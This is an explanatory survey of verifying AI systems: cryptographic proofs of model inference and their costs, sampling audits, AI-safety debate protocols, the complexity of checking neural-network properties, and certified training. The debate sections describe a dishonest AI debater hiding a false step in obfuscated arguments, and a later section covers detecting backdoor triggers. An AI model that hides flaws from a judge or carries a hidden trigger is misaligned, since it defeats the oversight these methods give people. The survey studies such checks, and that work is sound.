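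Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017), in *SafetyNets*, applied interactive proofs to networks with three and four layers. Their method requires networks made only of additions and multiplications, which rules out the ordinary ReLU, but the networks still recognised 99.4% of handwritten digits. Newer systems handle ReLUs and similar functions with lookup tables. The prover shows that each input and its output appear as a row in a table of correct pairs. Most systems also replace the verifier's random choices with a hash of the messages so far, so the prover can write the proof down and anyone can check it later.

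### What proving costs

The verifier saves work because the prover does much more. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons for the prover's extra work. Proofs need exact arithmetic modulo a prime, while AI chips are fast at approximate 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the computation. Doing this for one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the prover has to work through the layers one at a time.

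Even so, proving has become much faster. The table combines figures from Xia and colleagues and from Solberg. The hardware differs between rows, so the comparison is rough.

| System | Model | Proving time per token | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 s | under 200 kB |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.023 s | 135 MiB |
| Attestable (2026, company figures) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.019 s | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
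| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.009 s | 18.8 MB |

Solberg reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a factor of 70 to 95 for FlashProve. FlashProve's proofs also hide the weights, whereas Sable's would leak the weights of a closed model after about 20,000 proofs. But the time per token makes FlashProve look better than it is, because by default each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and confirms only the single token that follows. That works out at about nine seconds of proving per confirmed token.

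Checking one of Sable's proofs for 4,096 tokens takes 19 seconds on one processor core. A graphics card runs the model on those tokens in about two seconds, but the check uses far less computation. The same core would need more than 40 minutes to run the model, even if we generously assume it performs 100 billion operations per second.

However, producing and checking a proof together take dozens of times more computation than rerunning the model. An auditor who has the weights and a graphics card is usually better off rerunning it. Proofs make more sense if the company won't share its weights, or if many people want to check the same answer.

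An auditor can also rerun only a sample of the answers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends drawing the sample at random from records that the company committed to in advance. If the company tampers with 5% of its answers, an auditor who reruns 100 of them has a 0.6% chance of missing every altered one. But the auditor would almost certainly miss a single altered answer among a million. Rounding can make an honest rerun differ slightly from the original, so Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) had the company store a compact hash that tolerates small differences in the model's intermediate values. In their tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms.

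In *TAO*, two parties who disagree about a result narrow the dispute to one operation, and a referee checks only that operation. The same idea works for tasks that no computer program fully specifies.

### Debate

The sum-check protocol needs a formula for every step, and many tasks don't have one. For example, a person has to judge whether a contract clause is fair or whether a study has an obvious flaw. Theorists treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions, and the main theorems about proofs with a single prover fail when the computation includes an oracle. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second AI system that argues for the opposite answer and having a human judge between them.

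*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) calculates how much work two debaters and a judge must do to check a computation. Debater A carries out a task of T steps and writes them all down. Debater B points to one step that it says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step and the earlier entries it used. Identifying the step in a million-step task takes about 20 bits, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. Each debater does on the order of T log T steps, so telling the truth takes little more work than doing the task. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

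This version lets the judge question separate copies of the debaters that can't communicate. Without such copies, A can state what the computation's memory contained halfway through, and B can choose which half to dispute. After 20 rounds of halving, one step out of a million is left, but the judge's work grows with the amount of memory the task uses.

People don't always answer the same question the same way, so the paper also covers probabilistic judgements. Suppose that shifting the probability of each answer by at most δ changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements then grows with K² and still doesn't depend on T. But the constants are enormous. For K = 1, the protocol as written has the judge sample the disputed answer about 20 million times. A tighter analysis could probably lower that a lot.

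Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the bits a judge must read when the debaters are all-powerful. For a circuit with s logic gates, the judge needs only log₂ s + 3 bits, which give the disputed gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs. One token from a 70-billion-parameter model takes roughly 10¹⁵ gates or fewer, so the judge would read at most about 53 bits. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Proving that an explicit problem requires at least log₂ n + 6 bits would show that it needs at least 8n gates, whereas the best lower bound proved so far is about 5n.

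These small numbers depend on strong assumptions. The 2023 theorems assume that both debaters can accurately predict human judgement on any question, and that a person with enough time could have checked the whole written argument. One debater must also argue for the truth. The judge confirms only that the stated procedure leads to the claimed answer, so a debate about whether a plan is safe is no better than the procedure for deciding whether it is safe.

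### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out every step is often impractical, so A may instead split its claim into a few subclaims and let B choose one to attack. This lets A hide a false step where neither debater can find it. Suppose N is the product of two huge primes, and A claims that N is prime. A divides the numbers between 1 and N into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. B can run a quick test that shows N isn't prime, so it knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. But B would have to find a factor to say which one, and no known algorithm for ordinary computers can do that in a reasonable time. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments with debates.

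*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this. Instead of finding the flaw, B only has to give a probability for each subclaim. A then picks one subclaim and says whether B's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim, and a human judges the last one. A earns a reward only if it is right about the direction, and the reward is proportional to B's error. In the example, B gives each interval a 1 in 10 chance of containing the factor. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick an interval without one, and B's probability is off by only 0.1. If A splits that interval into ten again, the error falls to 0.01, so A gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

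A can lose with a true argument under these rules, because B can cast doubt on many subclaims at once. An honest A is guaranteed to win only if the argument is ρ-stable, meaning that if every subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, the claim that most did is stable with ρ = 4. In a chain of q steps that must all be right, ρ is q. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and a revision in July 2026 corrected the main theorem.

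With d levels of subclaims, training takes on the order of ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal, compared with qᵈ if B picks subclaims at random. This therefore saves no debates for a step-by-step mathematical proof, and the paper suggests checking such proofs by machine. It can save many for an argument from many studies, but the bound on B's work contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the savings appear only in very long arguments. The theorem guarantees correct answers only on average over questions, not in every debate. It also shows only that a good strategy for B exists. The construction in the proof uses the correct answers, so training would have to find the strategy some other way.

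Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They return to a single prover and assume that the task is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgements change. The verifier can then check a random sample of the judgements in the prover's record. If more than 1% of them are false, a sample of 500 misses all the false ones with probability below 0.7%. Asking several people the same question and taking the majority view can make some tasks robust. But if one bad clause can ruin a contract, checking the contract isn't a robust task, and a lone prover could hide the clause among thousands of good ones, whereas an opponent in a debate could point to it.

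## Proving a property for every input

A proof of correct inference covers a single form, but the regulator wants to know that no form leads to a dose above 10 milligrams. Every known method that can settle this for all networks takes an amount of computation that, in the worst case, grows exponentially, mainly with the number of inputs and layers. A few special kinds of network avoid this growth.

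### Complete verifiers

A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a limit on the output, and decides whether the output stays within the limit on the whole set. It is sound if it never approves an unsafe network, and complete if it always reaches a verdict. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown", which makes its task much easier. The set of inputs is usually a box, where each input can take any value between two bounds, such as 0 and 1. The box contains every form a patient could fill in, along with fractional answers that no patient could give. A network that is safe on the whole box is therefore safe on every form, but a dangerous input that the verifier finds may not match any real form.

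An unsafe network has a short certificate that it is unsafe, even though a box contains infinitely many inputs. The certificate lists which hidden units are positive at one dangerous input. This list determines whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero, so the network reduces to a linear formula. A linear program, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, then finds a dangerous input in polynomial time. Finding a dangerous input is therefore in NP. Wurm (2026) points out in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that this argument is the simplest case of a theorem Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985.

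In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a proof that verification is NP-hard, along with a verifier called Reluplex. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and extended it to networks with one hidden layer.

### Counting linear regions

The network described earlier computes the dose as 4 + 20·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, the dose is 4. Otherwise it is 20x₁ + 20x₂ − 16, which is largest at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where it equals 24. Two small linear programs, one for each region where the formula is linear, therefore verify this network completely.

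A network with more hidden units has more regions. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line for two inputs and a plane for three. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) uses the standard bound on the number of regions that n such boundaries create in d dimensions, which is the number of ways to choose at most d of the n boundaries.

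For 100 hidden units and 10 inputs, the bound is about 1.9 × 10¹³ regions. (The simpler bound nᵈ, common in the theory, gives 10²⁰.) One forward pass takes only 1,100 multiplications. Each region's linear program has at least 100 inequalities in 10 variables, so reading it takes about as long as a forward pass, and going through all the regions takes at least as much computation as 19 trillion passes. Doubling the inputs to 20 roughly doubles the time for a forward pass but raises the bound to 7 × 10²⁰ regions.

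A second hidden layer can cut each of these regions again. With 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, the bound is about 4 × 10²⁶ regions, while a forward pass takes 11,100 multiplications. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, generalize this to networks with d inputs, at most n units per hidden layer, and ℓ layers including the output layer. Enumerating the regions of such a network takes n^((ℓ−1)d) steps times a polynomial in the network's size.

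Practical verifiers rarely go through every region. They first compute rough bounds on each unit, and don't need to split a region at a unit that is always on or always off within it. In a small box around one input, this may be true of most units. Verifiers have improved steadily in annual competitions, but the difficulty still varies a lot between benchmarks.

### Turning a formula into a network

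The lower bounds come from networks that encode logical formulas. If each input is 0 or 1, one hidden unit per clause is enough. Let a, b and c be the values of the three terms in a clause, where "x" has the value x and "not x" has the value 1 − x. Then max(0, 1 − a − b − c) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise, so the sum of these units is the number of false clauses. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the output is at least 1 on every input, so a verifier that can check this property decides satisfiability.

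This works for clauses of any length, so we can use the CNF-SAT hypothesis. It implies that, for any ε > 0, no algorithm can verify every one-hidden-layer network with n yes/no inputs in time 2^((1−ε)n) times a polynomial in the number of hidden units. If the hypothesis holds, trying all 2^n inputs is close to the best possible worst-case method when n is large.

The same network is useless on a box. If every input is 1/2, the terms in a clause with three terms add up to 1.5, so every unit outputs 0 whether or not the formula is satisfiable. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, solves this problem with four hidden units per clause, while still using only one hidden layer. Three of them compute max(0, a − 1/2), max(0, b − 1/2) and max(0, c − 1/2), and each has output weight 2/3. The fourth computes max(0, (a + b + c)/3 − 1/3) and has output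 weight −1. On yes/no inputs, they contribute the following amounts to the output:

| True terms in the clause | First three units | Fourth unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

Every true clause adds 1/3 to the output, no matter how many of its terms are true. If the formula has m clauses and an assignment makes u of them false, the output is (m − u)/3.

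Fractional inputs can't produce a higher output than inputs of 0 and 1. Moving an input a distance δ away from 0 or 1 lowers the output by δ/3 for each occurrence of that variable in the formula. It can also raise the output by at most δ/3 for each occurrence in a clause that was false, so the loss is at least as large as the gain. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 therefore never lowers the output. The maximum over the whole box is (m − u)/3, where u is now the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

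For example, take the formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃). The input (1, 1, 0) makes only the first clause true, so the output is 1/3. The input (1, 0, 0) makes both clauses true, so the output is 2/3. If every input is 1/2, the output is −1/3. A complete verifier checking whether the output is at most 1/3 on the whole box must return "no". If it also returns an input that breaks the limit, rounding that input gives a satisfying assignment. For m clauses, the limit is (m − 1)/3.

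A forward pass through this network takes about ten multiplications per clause. If a complete verifier never needed more than a polynomial number of forward passes, it would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time and P would equal NP. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), a much stronger bound holds. Since the network's size is proportional to the formula's, the framework of Brunner and colleagues implies that, for any ε > 0, no algorithm verifies all networks of size L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), or in time 2^(d^(1−ε)) times a polynomial in L, where d is the number of inputs.

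The algorithms that refuted ETH apply to these particular networks, because anyone can read the formula off the weights and solve it. But both Anthropic's and OpenAI's algorithms are far too slow to use. Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's algorithm in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* and calculated how large a formula must be before the algorithm's proven bound beats the best older algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the crossover is at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses.

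Approximating the maximum is NP-hard too. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The network's maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so an estimate within 5% would be enough to tell them apart. Allowing a larger error doesn't make the problem easier. If we subtract (m − 1)/3 from the output and apply one more ReLU, the maximum is 1/3 for a satisfiable formula and 0 for any other. An estimate correct to within any fixed factor has to be 0 when the true value is 0, so it would still decide satisfiability. Froese and colleagues proved that approximation within any factor is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.

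### Few inputs, many layers

These constructions need one input for every variable in the formula, but a controller with ten sensor readings has far fewer inputs. Froese and colleagues showed that even when the number of inputs d is small, verification is unlikely to be possible in a number of steps like 2ᵈ times n², where the exponent of n doesn't depend on d. They did this by encoding a different problem, in which the points of a graph are split into k groups, some pairs of points are linked, and the task is to choose one point from each group so that all the chosen points are linked to one another.

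Their network has only k inputs, one per group, because the value of each input selects a point from its group. Each point has a number as its label, and the labels are chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. Three ReLUs can make a narrow spike that rises from 0 to 1 and back. The network has a spike at each label and, for each linked pair, a spike at the sum of the two labels. Suppose the first group has labels 1 and 2, the second has labels 4 and 8, and only points 1 and 8 are linked. The link then adds a spike at x₁ + x₂ = 9. The input (1, 8) gives an output of 3, with one unit from each label and one from the link, while (2, 8) gives 2. In general, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if one point can be chosen from each group so that every pair is linked, and at least 1 lower otherwise.

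So if FPT ≠ W[1], no verifier runs in time F(d) times a fixed power of the network's size, where d is the number of inputs and F is any computable function. The exponent has to grow with d. ETH used to imply that it must grow in proportion to d, which made enumerating the regions "essentially optimal" for a fixed number of layers. Since ETH is false, this stronger bound now requires assuming directly that finding k mutually linked points among n takes n^(ck) steps for some constant c > 0. That assumption is still plausible. Chukhin notes that the refutations of ETH aren't known to give a faster algorithm for this problem, and proves unconditionally that constant-depth circuits need n^(ck) gates for it over a wide range of k, with a constant c that depends on the depth.

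Even so, an "essentially optimal" algorithm could be much slower than the fastest possible one. A graph with V points can have about V²/2 links, so the network can have about 1.5V² hidden units. The best known algorithm for finding k mutually linked points takes about V^(0.79k) steps, which is roughly n^(0.4d) for a network with n hidden units and d = k inputs. Even if that algorithm is optimal, the reduction doesn't rule out a verifier that takes n^(0.4d) steps. For 100 hidden units and 10 inputs, that would be about 10⁸ steps instead of 10²⁰.

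Depth makes verification hard even with a single input variable. Two ReLUs can compute 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2), which rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying this function k times in a row produces 2ᵏ linear pieces with only 2k hidden units. One number between 0 and 1 can therefore hold k yes/no answers as binary digits, which later layers can extract one at a time. Froese and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a deep network with one input variable ever has a positive output. They also showed that, if FPT ≠ W[1], the exponent of the network's size in the running time must grow with the number of layers.

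Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for networks with only four units per layer. They also studied a network whose output becomes its next input, as in a controller that runs in a loop. Four numbers are enough for such a network to imitate any computer program, because a single number can store a memory of any length in its digits. If the loop can run for any number of steps, no algorithm can decide in general whether it ever reaches a dangerous state. This result assumes exact arithmetic with unlimited digits. A real chip has finitely many states, so the question is decidable in principle, although the number of states is enormous.

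### Lipschitz constants

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If the constant is small, a misread answer can't change the dose much. For a ReLU network, the constant is the steepest slope in any linear region, so enumerating the regions finds it.

Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the constant is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer, when the change in the input is measured as straight-line distance. Froese and colleagues extended this to the other common measures and showed that, as with verification, the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of inputs if FPT ≠ W[1]. With two or more hidden layers, the same is true for approximating the constant within any fixed factor.

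The problem becomes easy for input-convex networks, in which no weight after the first layer is negative. The output of such a network is a convex function, so its slope in any direction never decreases as you move in that direction. The slope in each direction is therefore steepest very far out, and a single forward pass with all the constants b set to zero gives it. If we measure the change in the input by adding up the sizes of the changes in all the entries, only the two directions along each input matter, so d inputs take 2d forward passes, or 200 for the hospital's 100 answers. If we use the largest single change instead, there are 2ᵈ directions to try, which is about a thousand passes for ten inputs but far too many to run for a hundred.

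The network that computes 4 + 20·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is input-convex. Without the constant terms 4 and −1, it computes 20·max(0, x₁ + x₂), which gives 20 for the input (1, 0) and 40 for (1, 1). The network's Lipschitz constant is 20 if the distance between two inputs is the sum of the absolute differences in x₁ and x₂, and 40 if it is the larger of those differences.

### Networks that are easier to verify

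Enumerating the regions is practical when a network has very few inputs. A network with 100 hidden units in one layer has at most 5,051 regions if it has two inputs and at most 166,751 if it has three. Ferlez and Shoukry proved that verifying a network with one hidden layer takes polynomial time for any fixed number of inputs.

They proved the same for two-level lattice networks, which compute several linear functions of the input, take the minimum within each of several groups, and output the largest of these minima. Inside a region where the order of the linear functions doesn't change, the output is the same linear function. N linear functions have about N²/2 boundaries where two of them are equal, so there are at most about N^(2d) regions.

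The hospital's question is easier still for such a network. The dose exceeds 10 only if, for some input, every function in one of the groups exceeds 10. One linear program per group can check this, however many inputs there are. The hard part is writing the network in lattice form. A deep network can contain exponentially many different linear functions, and its lattice form needs all of them. A polynomial-time method for converting any network would imply that P equals NP.

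If a network is input-convex, a single linear program finds its lowest dose on a box, but finding its highest is still NP-hard. One example is a network that takes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each point i of a graph and outputs the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all linked pairs. Two ReLUs compute each term, and the network is input-convex. Soltanalian notes that its maximum output is the largest number of links that can run between two groups when the points are split in two, and finding this number is a classic NP-hard problem.

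An auditor may also want to know whether a layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, since an injective layer loses no information. For networks with one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues cite an algorithm that takes (d + 1)ᵈ steps times a fixed power of n, where d is the number of inputs and n is the width of the layer. With three inputs, the first factor is 64 at any width. For networks with two hidden layers, no algorithm can limit the dependence on width to a fixed power in this way if FPT ≠ W[1].

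### Small savings over exhaustive search

Verifying a network with n yes/no inputs even slightly faster than by trying all 2ⁿ input combinations could have major consequences for complexity theory. In 2010, Ryan Williams showed that algorithms that narrowly beat exhaustive search lead to proofs that certain problems have no small circuits. Complexity theorists had looked for such proofs for decades with little success.

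His argument concerns NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked by a computer in exponential time. Suppose small circuits of some type could solve every problem in NEXP.

1. The solutions would then have short descriptions. For a solution of 2ⁿ bits, some small circuit would take a position i and output the bit at that position.
2. A nondeterministic machine could guess this circuit instead of the whole solution.
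3. To check its guess, the machine has to make sure that the solution violates none of about 2ⁿ constraints. Another small circuit can take the number of a constraint and output 1 if the solution violates it. The machine therefore only has to decide whether any input makes this second circuit output 1.
4. Exhaustive search takes about 2ⁿ steps, as long as solving the original problem. A slightly faster method would let the machine solve every such problem in less time than the nondeterministic version of the time hierarchy theorem allows.

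The assumption is therefore false, and some problem in NEXP has no small circuits of that type. The saving only has to be a factor that grows faster than every fixed power of n.

ReLU networks can imitate threshold circuits, whose gates output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches some value and 0 otherwise. For an integer t, max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t) is 1 if t is at least 0 and 0 if it is negative, so two ReLUs can replace one gate. If a verifier achieved the required saving on all polynomial-size networks with yes/no inputs, for every fixed number of layers, then some problem in NEXP would have no polynomial-size threshold circuits of constant depth. Proving that such a verifier works would therefore be at least as hard as proving this lower bound, though the verifier may well exist.

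The speedups proven so far apply only to small circuits. In 2016, Suguru Tamaki published an algorithm for threshold circuits with two layers of gates, which correspond to networks with one hidden layer. It runs in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, by the required margin, if the number of gates is below n² divided by a certain power of log n. For deeper circuits, Ruiwen Chen, Rahul Santhanam and Srikanth Srinivasan gave an algorithm that handles only circuits with slightly more connections than inputs, about n^(1+ε), where ε shrinks quickly with depth. That is far fewer than the n² connections in a single dense layer.

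Refuting ETH would also give lower bounds in this way. Hamid Jahanjou, Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola showed in 2013 that if ETH is false, then some problem solvable in exponential time with free answers to NP questions has no linear-size circuits. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) derives lower bounds for circuits with additional types of gate.

### Triggers and uncertain weights

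Some safety questions are harder than verification, such as whether a network has a backdoor, a trigger that makes it misbehave on every input to which someone adds it. Checking a single proposed trigger is a verification problem, and there may be exponentially many triggers to try. Wurm proved that if the trigger consists of symbols from a finite list, deciding whether a backdoor exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP. A polynomial number of verification queries therefore can't solve the problem unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think is unlikely.

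Uncertainty about the weights makes verification harder in another way. Radiation or a deliberate attack can flip bits in a chip's memory, and analog chips store weights imprecisely. The hospital might ask whether any combination of a form and small errors in the weights leads to a dangerous dose. If the weights are known, a network without ReLUs is a linear formula, and a single linear program verifies it. But two such layers with one unit each compute w₂w₁x, and if w₁ and w₂ are unknown, the verifier must handle products of unknowns.

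Wurm showed that larger networks of this kind can encode arbitrary systems of polynomial equations, so finding a dangerous combination is complete for the class ∃ℝ. This class contains NP and is probably larger, partly because a solution may include irrational numbers, which can't be written out exactly in digits and checked. The problem is just as hard if each weight can vary only within a narrow interval whose width shrinks polynomially as the network grows.

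## Cheaper verification with weaker guarantees

The hospital can verify its network with far less computation if it accepts a weaker guarantee. For example, the verifier might sometimes return "unknown", or the result might cover only inputs close to one patient's form.

### Adding noise to the weights

The networks that encode logical formulas have carefully chosen weights, such as 2/3 and −1. If small errors in the weights made every such network easy to verify, the hospital could add a little random noise to its own weights, then verify and use the noisy version, giving up only the exact network it had trained.

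Soltanalian proved that adding noise to the weights can't guarantee polynomial-time verification for every network, unless every problem in NP is also in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most complexity theorists think that's false. The proof applies to sound and complete verifiers, with running time averaged over the noise. It starts with a network whose weights lie between −1 and 1, and adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and constant. The refutations of ETH and SETH don't affect the result.

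The proof reuses the networks with four hidden units per clause. For a formula with m clauses, their maximum output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.3m if it is far from satisfiable. A safety limit halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.0167m, on each side. The noise changes each weight by about 0.0004 on average. The largest effects these changes can have on the output add up to at most about 0.009m on average, little more than half the margin. Since the changes are independent, the total is rarely far above its average. The noise changes the correct verdict with probability at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for the 64 or more clauses that the proof requires.

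The margin remains large enough because it grows as fast as the total noise. If the two kinds of formula differed by only one false clause, the margin would stay at 1/6 while the noise kept growing with the network. Soltanalian calculated the highest noise level at which the argument still works as a network becomes 128 times larger. This limit stayed near 0.0011 when the margin grew with the network, but fell to about 0.000008 when the margin was fixed.

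The theorem doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, with or without noise. It also doesn't rule out fast verifiers for special kinds of network, such as those with few inputs or few units that can switch on and off.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a very fast incomplete method. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, one layer at a time. The true values always lie within these bounds, so IBP is sound, but the bounds may be too wide to show whether a safety property holds.

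Suppose the dose depends on whether two answers differ. A network with two hidden units computes it as 4 + 5h₁ + 5h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁). Each input can take any value between 0 and 1.

1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1.
2. After the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1.
3. The dose therefore lies between 4 and 14.

The true maximum is 9, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive. The network is safe, but IBP can't rule out a dose above 10, so it returns "unknown".

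For a dense layer, IBP can represent each range as a midpoint and a radius. It multiplies the midpoints by the weights W and adds the constants b to get the new midpoints, then multiplies the radii by the absolute values of the weights to get the new radii. In the example, both inputs have midpoint 1/2 and radius 1/2, so x₁ − x₂ has midpoint 0 and radius 1. With n inputs and n outputs, the two multiplications take about 4n² operations, so IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes, however many input points the box contains.

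Splitting the box gives tighter bounds. If we cut the range of each input in half, we get four smaller boxes, and IBP gives a maximum of 9 on every one of them. This proves that the network is safe, using as much computation as eight forward passes. But doing the same with 100 inputs would produce 2¹⁰⁰ boxes.

The bounds also get looser with depth. Suppose one layer replaces two values a and b with a + b and a − b, and the next recovers a as half the sum of these and b as half their difference. Added constants keep all the bounds positive, so the ReLUs change nothing. If a and b each have a range of width 1, IBP gives a + b and a − b ranges of width 2, and the recovered a and b also get ranges of width 2. Each such pair of layers doubles the width, so after 20 layers the ranges are 1,024 times too wide.

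### Linear bounds

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, bounds each unit by linear functions instead of two numbers. If z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. In the example, h₁ is therefore at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When we add these, x₁ and x₂ cancel, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 and the dose is at most 9, which is the true maximum, found without splitting. The 20 layers of sums and differences add no error, because linear bounds handle multiplication and addition exactly. Errors come only from units that can be either on or off within the box.

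The tighter bounds require much more computation. CROWN works backwards from each hidden layer to the inputs, and every step back through a layer of width n multiplies two n × n matrices. Standard matrix multiplication takes about 2n³ operations for this, or n times as many as running the layer. For a network with 10 hidden layers of 1,000 units, computing both the upper and lower bounds takes about as many operations as 9,000 forward passes. CROWN-IBP, a variant that needs less computation, uses intervals for the hidden layers and works backwards only from the output. For a network with a single output, it takes about as many operations as four forward passes, but its bounds are usually looser than CROWN's.

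Later versions spend more computation to get tighter bounds. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on max(0, z). α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to improve the choice of α, recomputing the bounds at every step. α,β-CROWN also splits the problem into cases, such as a unit being on or off, and bounds each case separately. Enough splitting makes the verifier complete, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

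### Limits of convex relaxations

All of these bounds are convex relaxations, which replace the set of values the units can take with a larger convex set, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof that even the tightest standard relaxation of single units can't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) presents a tighter relaxation that considers all the inputs to a unit instead of only their weighted sum, and can still be solved in polynomial time.

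Relaxing several units together gives even tighter bounds, but Mao and colleagues proved that the bounds can't always be exact, even if the relaxation handles every unit in a layer jointly. In their example, two hidden units can output (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains (1, 1), because it is halfway between them. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. Its true minimum is 1, but it would be 0 at (1, 1), so the relaxation can't give a lower bound above 0.

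On other networks, the error can be arbitrarily large, even for methods that handle a fixed number of layers together. Adding suitable ReLUs without changing what the network computes, or splitting the input box into suitable pieces, can make the bounds exact. Unless P = NP, neither approach can be fast on every network, and every fast method must give very loose bounds on some networks, because approximating the maximum within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

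### Training networks to be easy to verify

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by penalising loose bounds during training. It is usually applied to image classifiers, to make them robust to small changes in an image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the network's answer.

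In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) combined two training penalties. One measures errors on images altered by an attack, and the other uses interval bounds on all the allowed changes. They compared the resulting networks with networks of the same architecture trained only against attacks. In the table, pixel values run from 0 to 1.

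| Images | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy, attack training only | Accuracy, certified training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

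The networks trained only against attacks resisted most attacks, but their certified accuracy was roughly zero. The verifier failed to prove any of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds each. Certified training therefore greatly improves certified accuracy, but it lowers ordinary accuracy by about 7 to 20 percentage points on anything harder than digits.

Surprisingly, training with loose interval bounds gives better results than training with tighter linear ones. Melis and colleagues cite the possible explanation that tighter bounds make the training penalty less smooth and harder to minimise. Lowering the weight on the interval penalty improves ordinary accuracy and, at first, certified accuracy, but below some point the network quickly becomes impossible to certify.

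Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a newer CIFAR-10 network with 83.5% accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy for changes of up to 2/255. Such figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that researchers often tune their training settings on the test images, and that tuning on separate images always gave worse results. They also found little progress for changes of up to 8/255, where the original interval method is still competitive.

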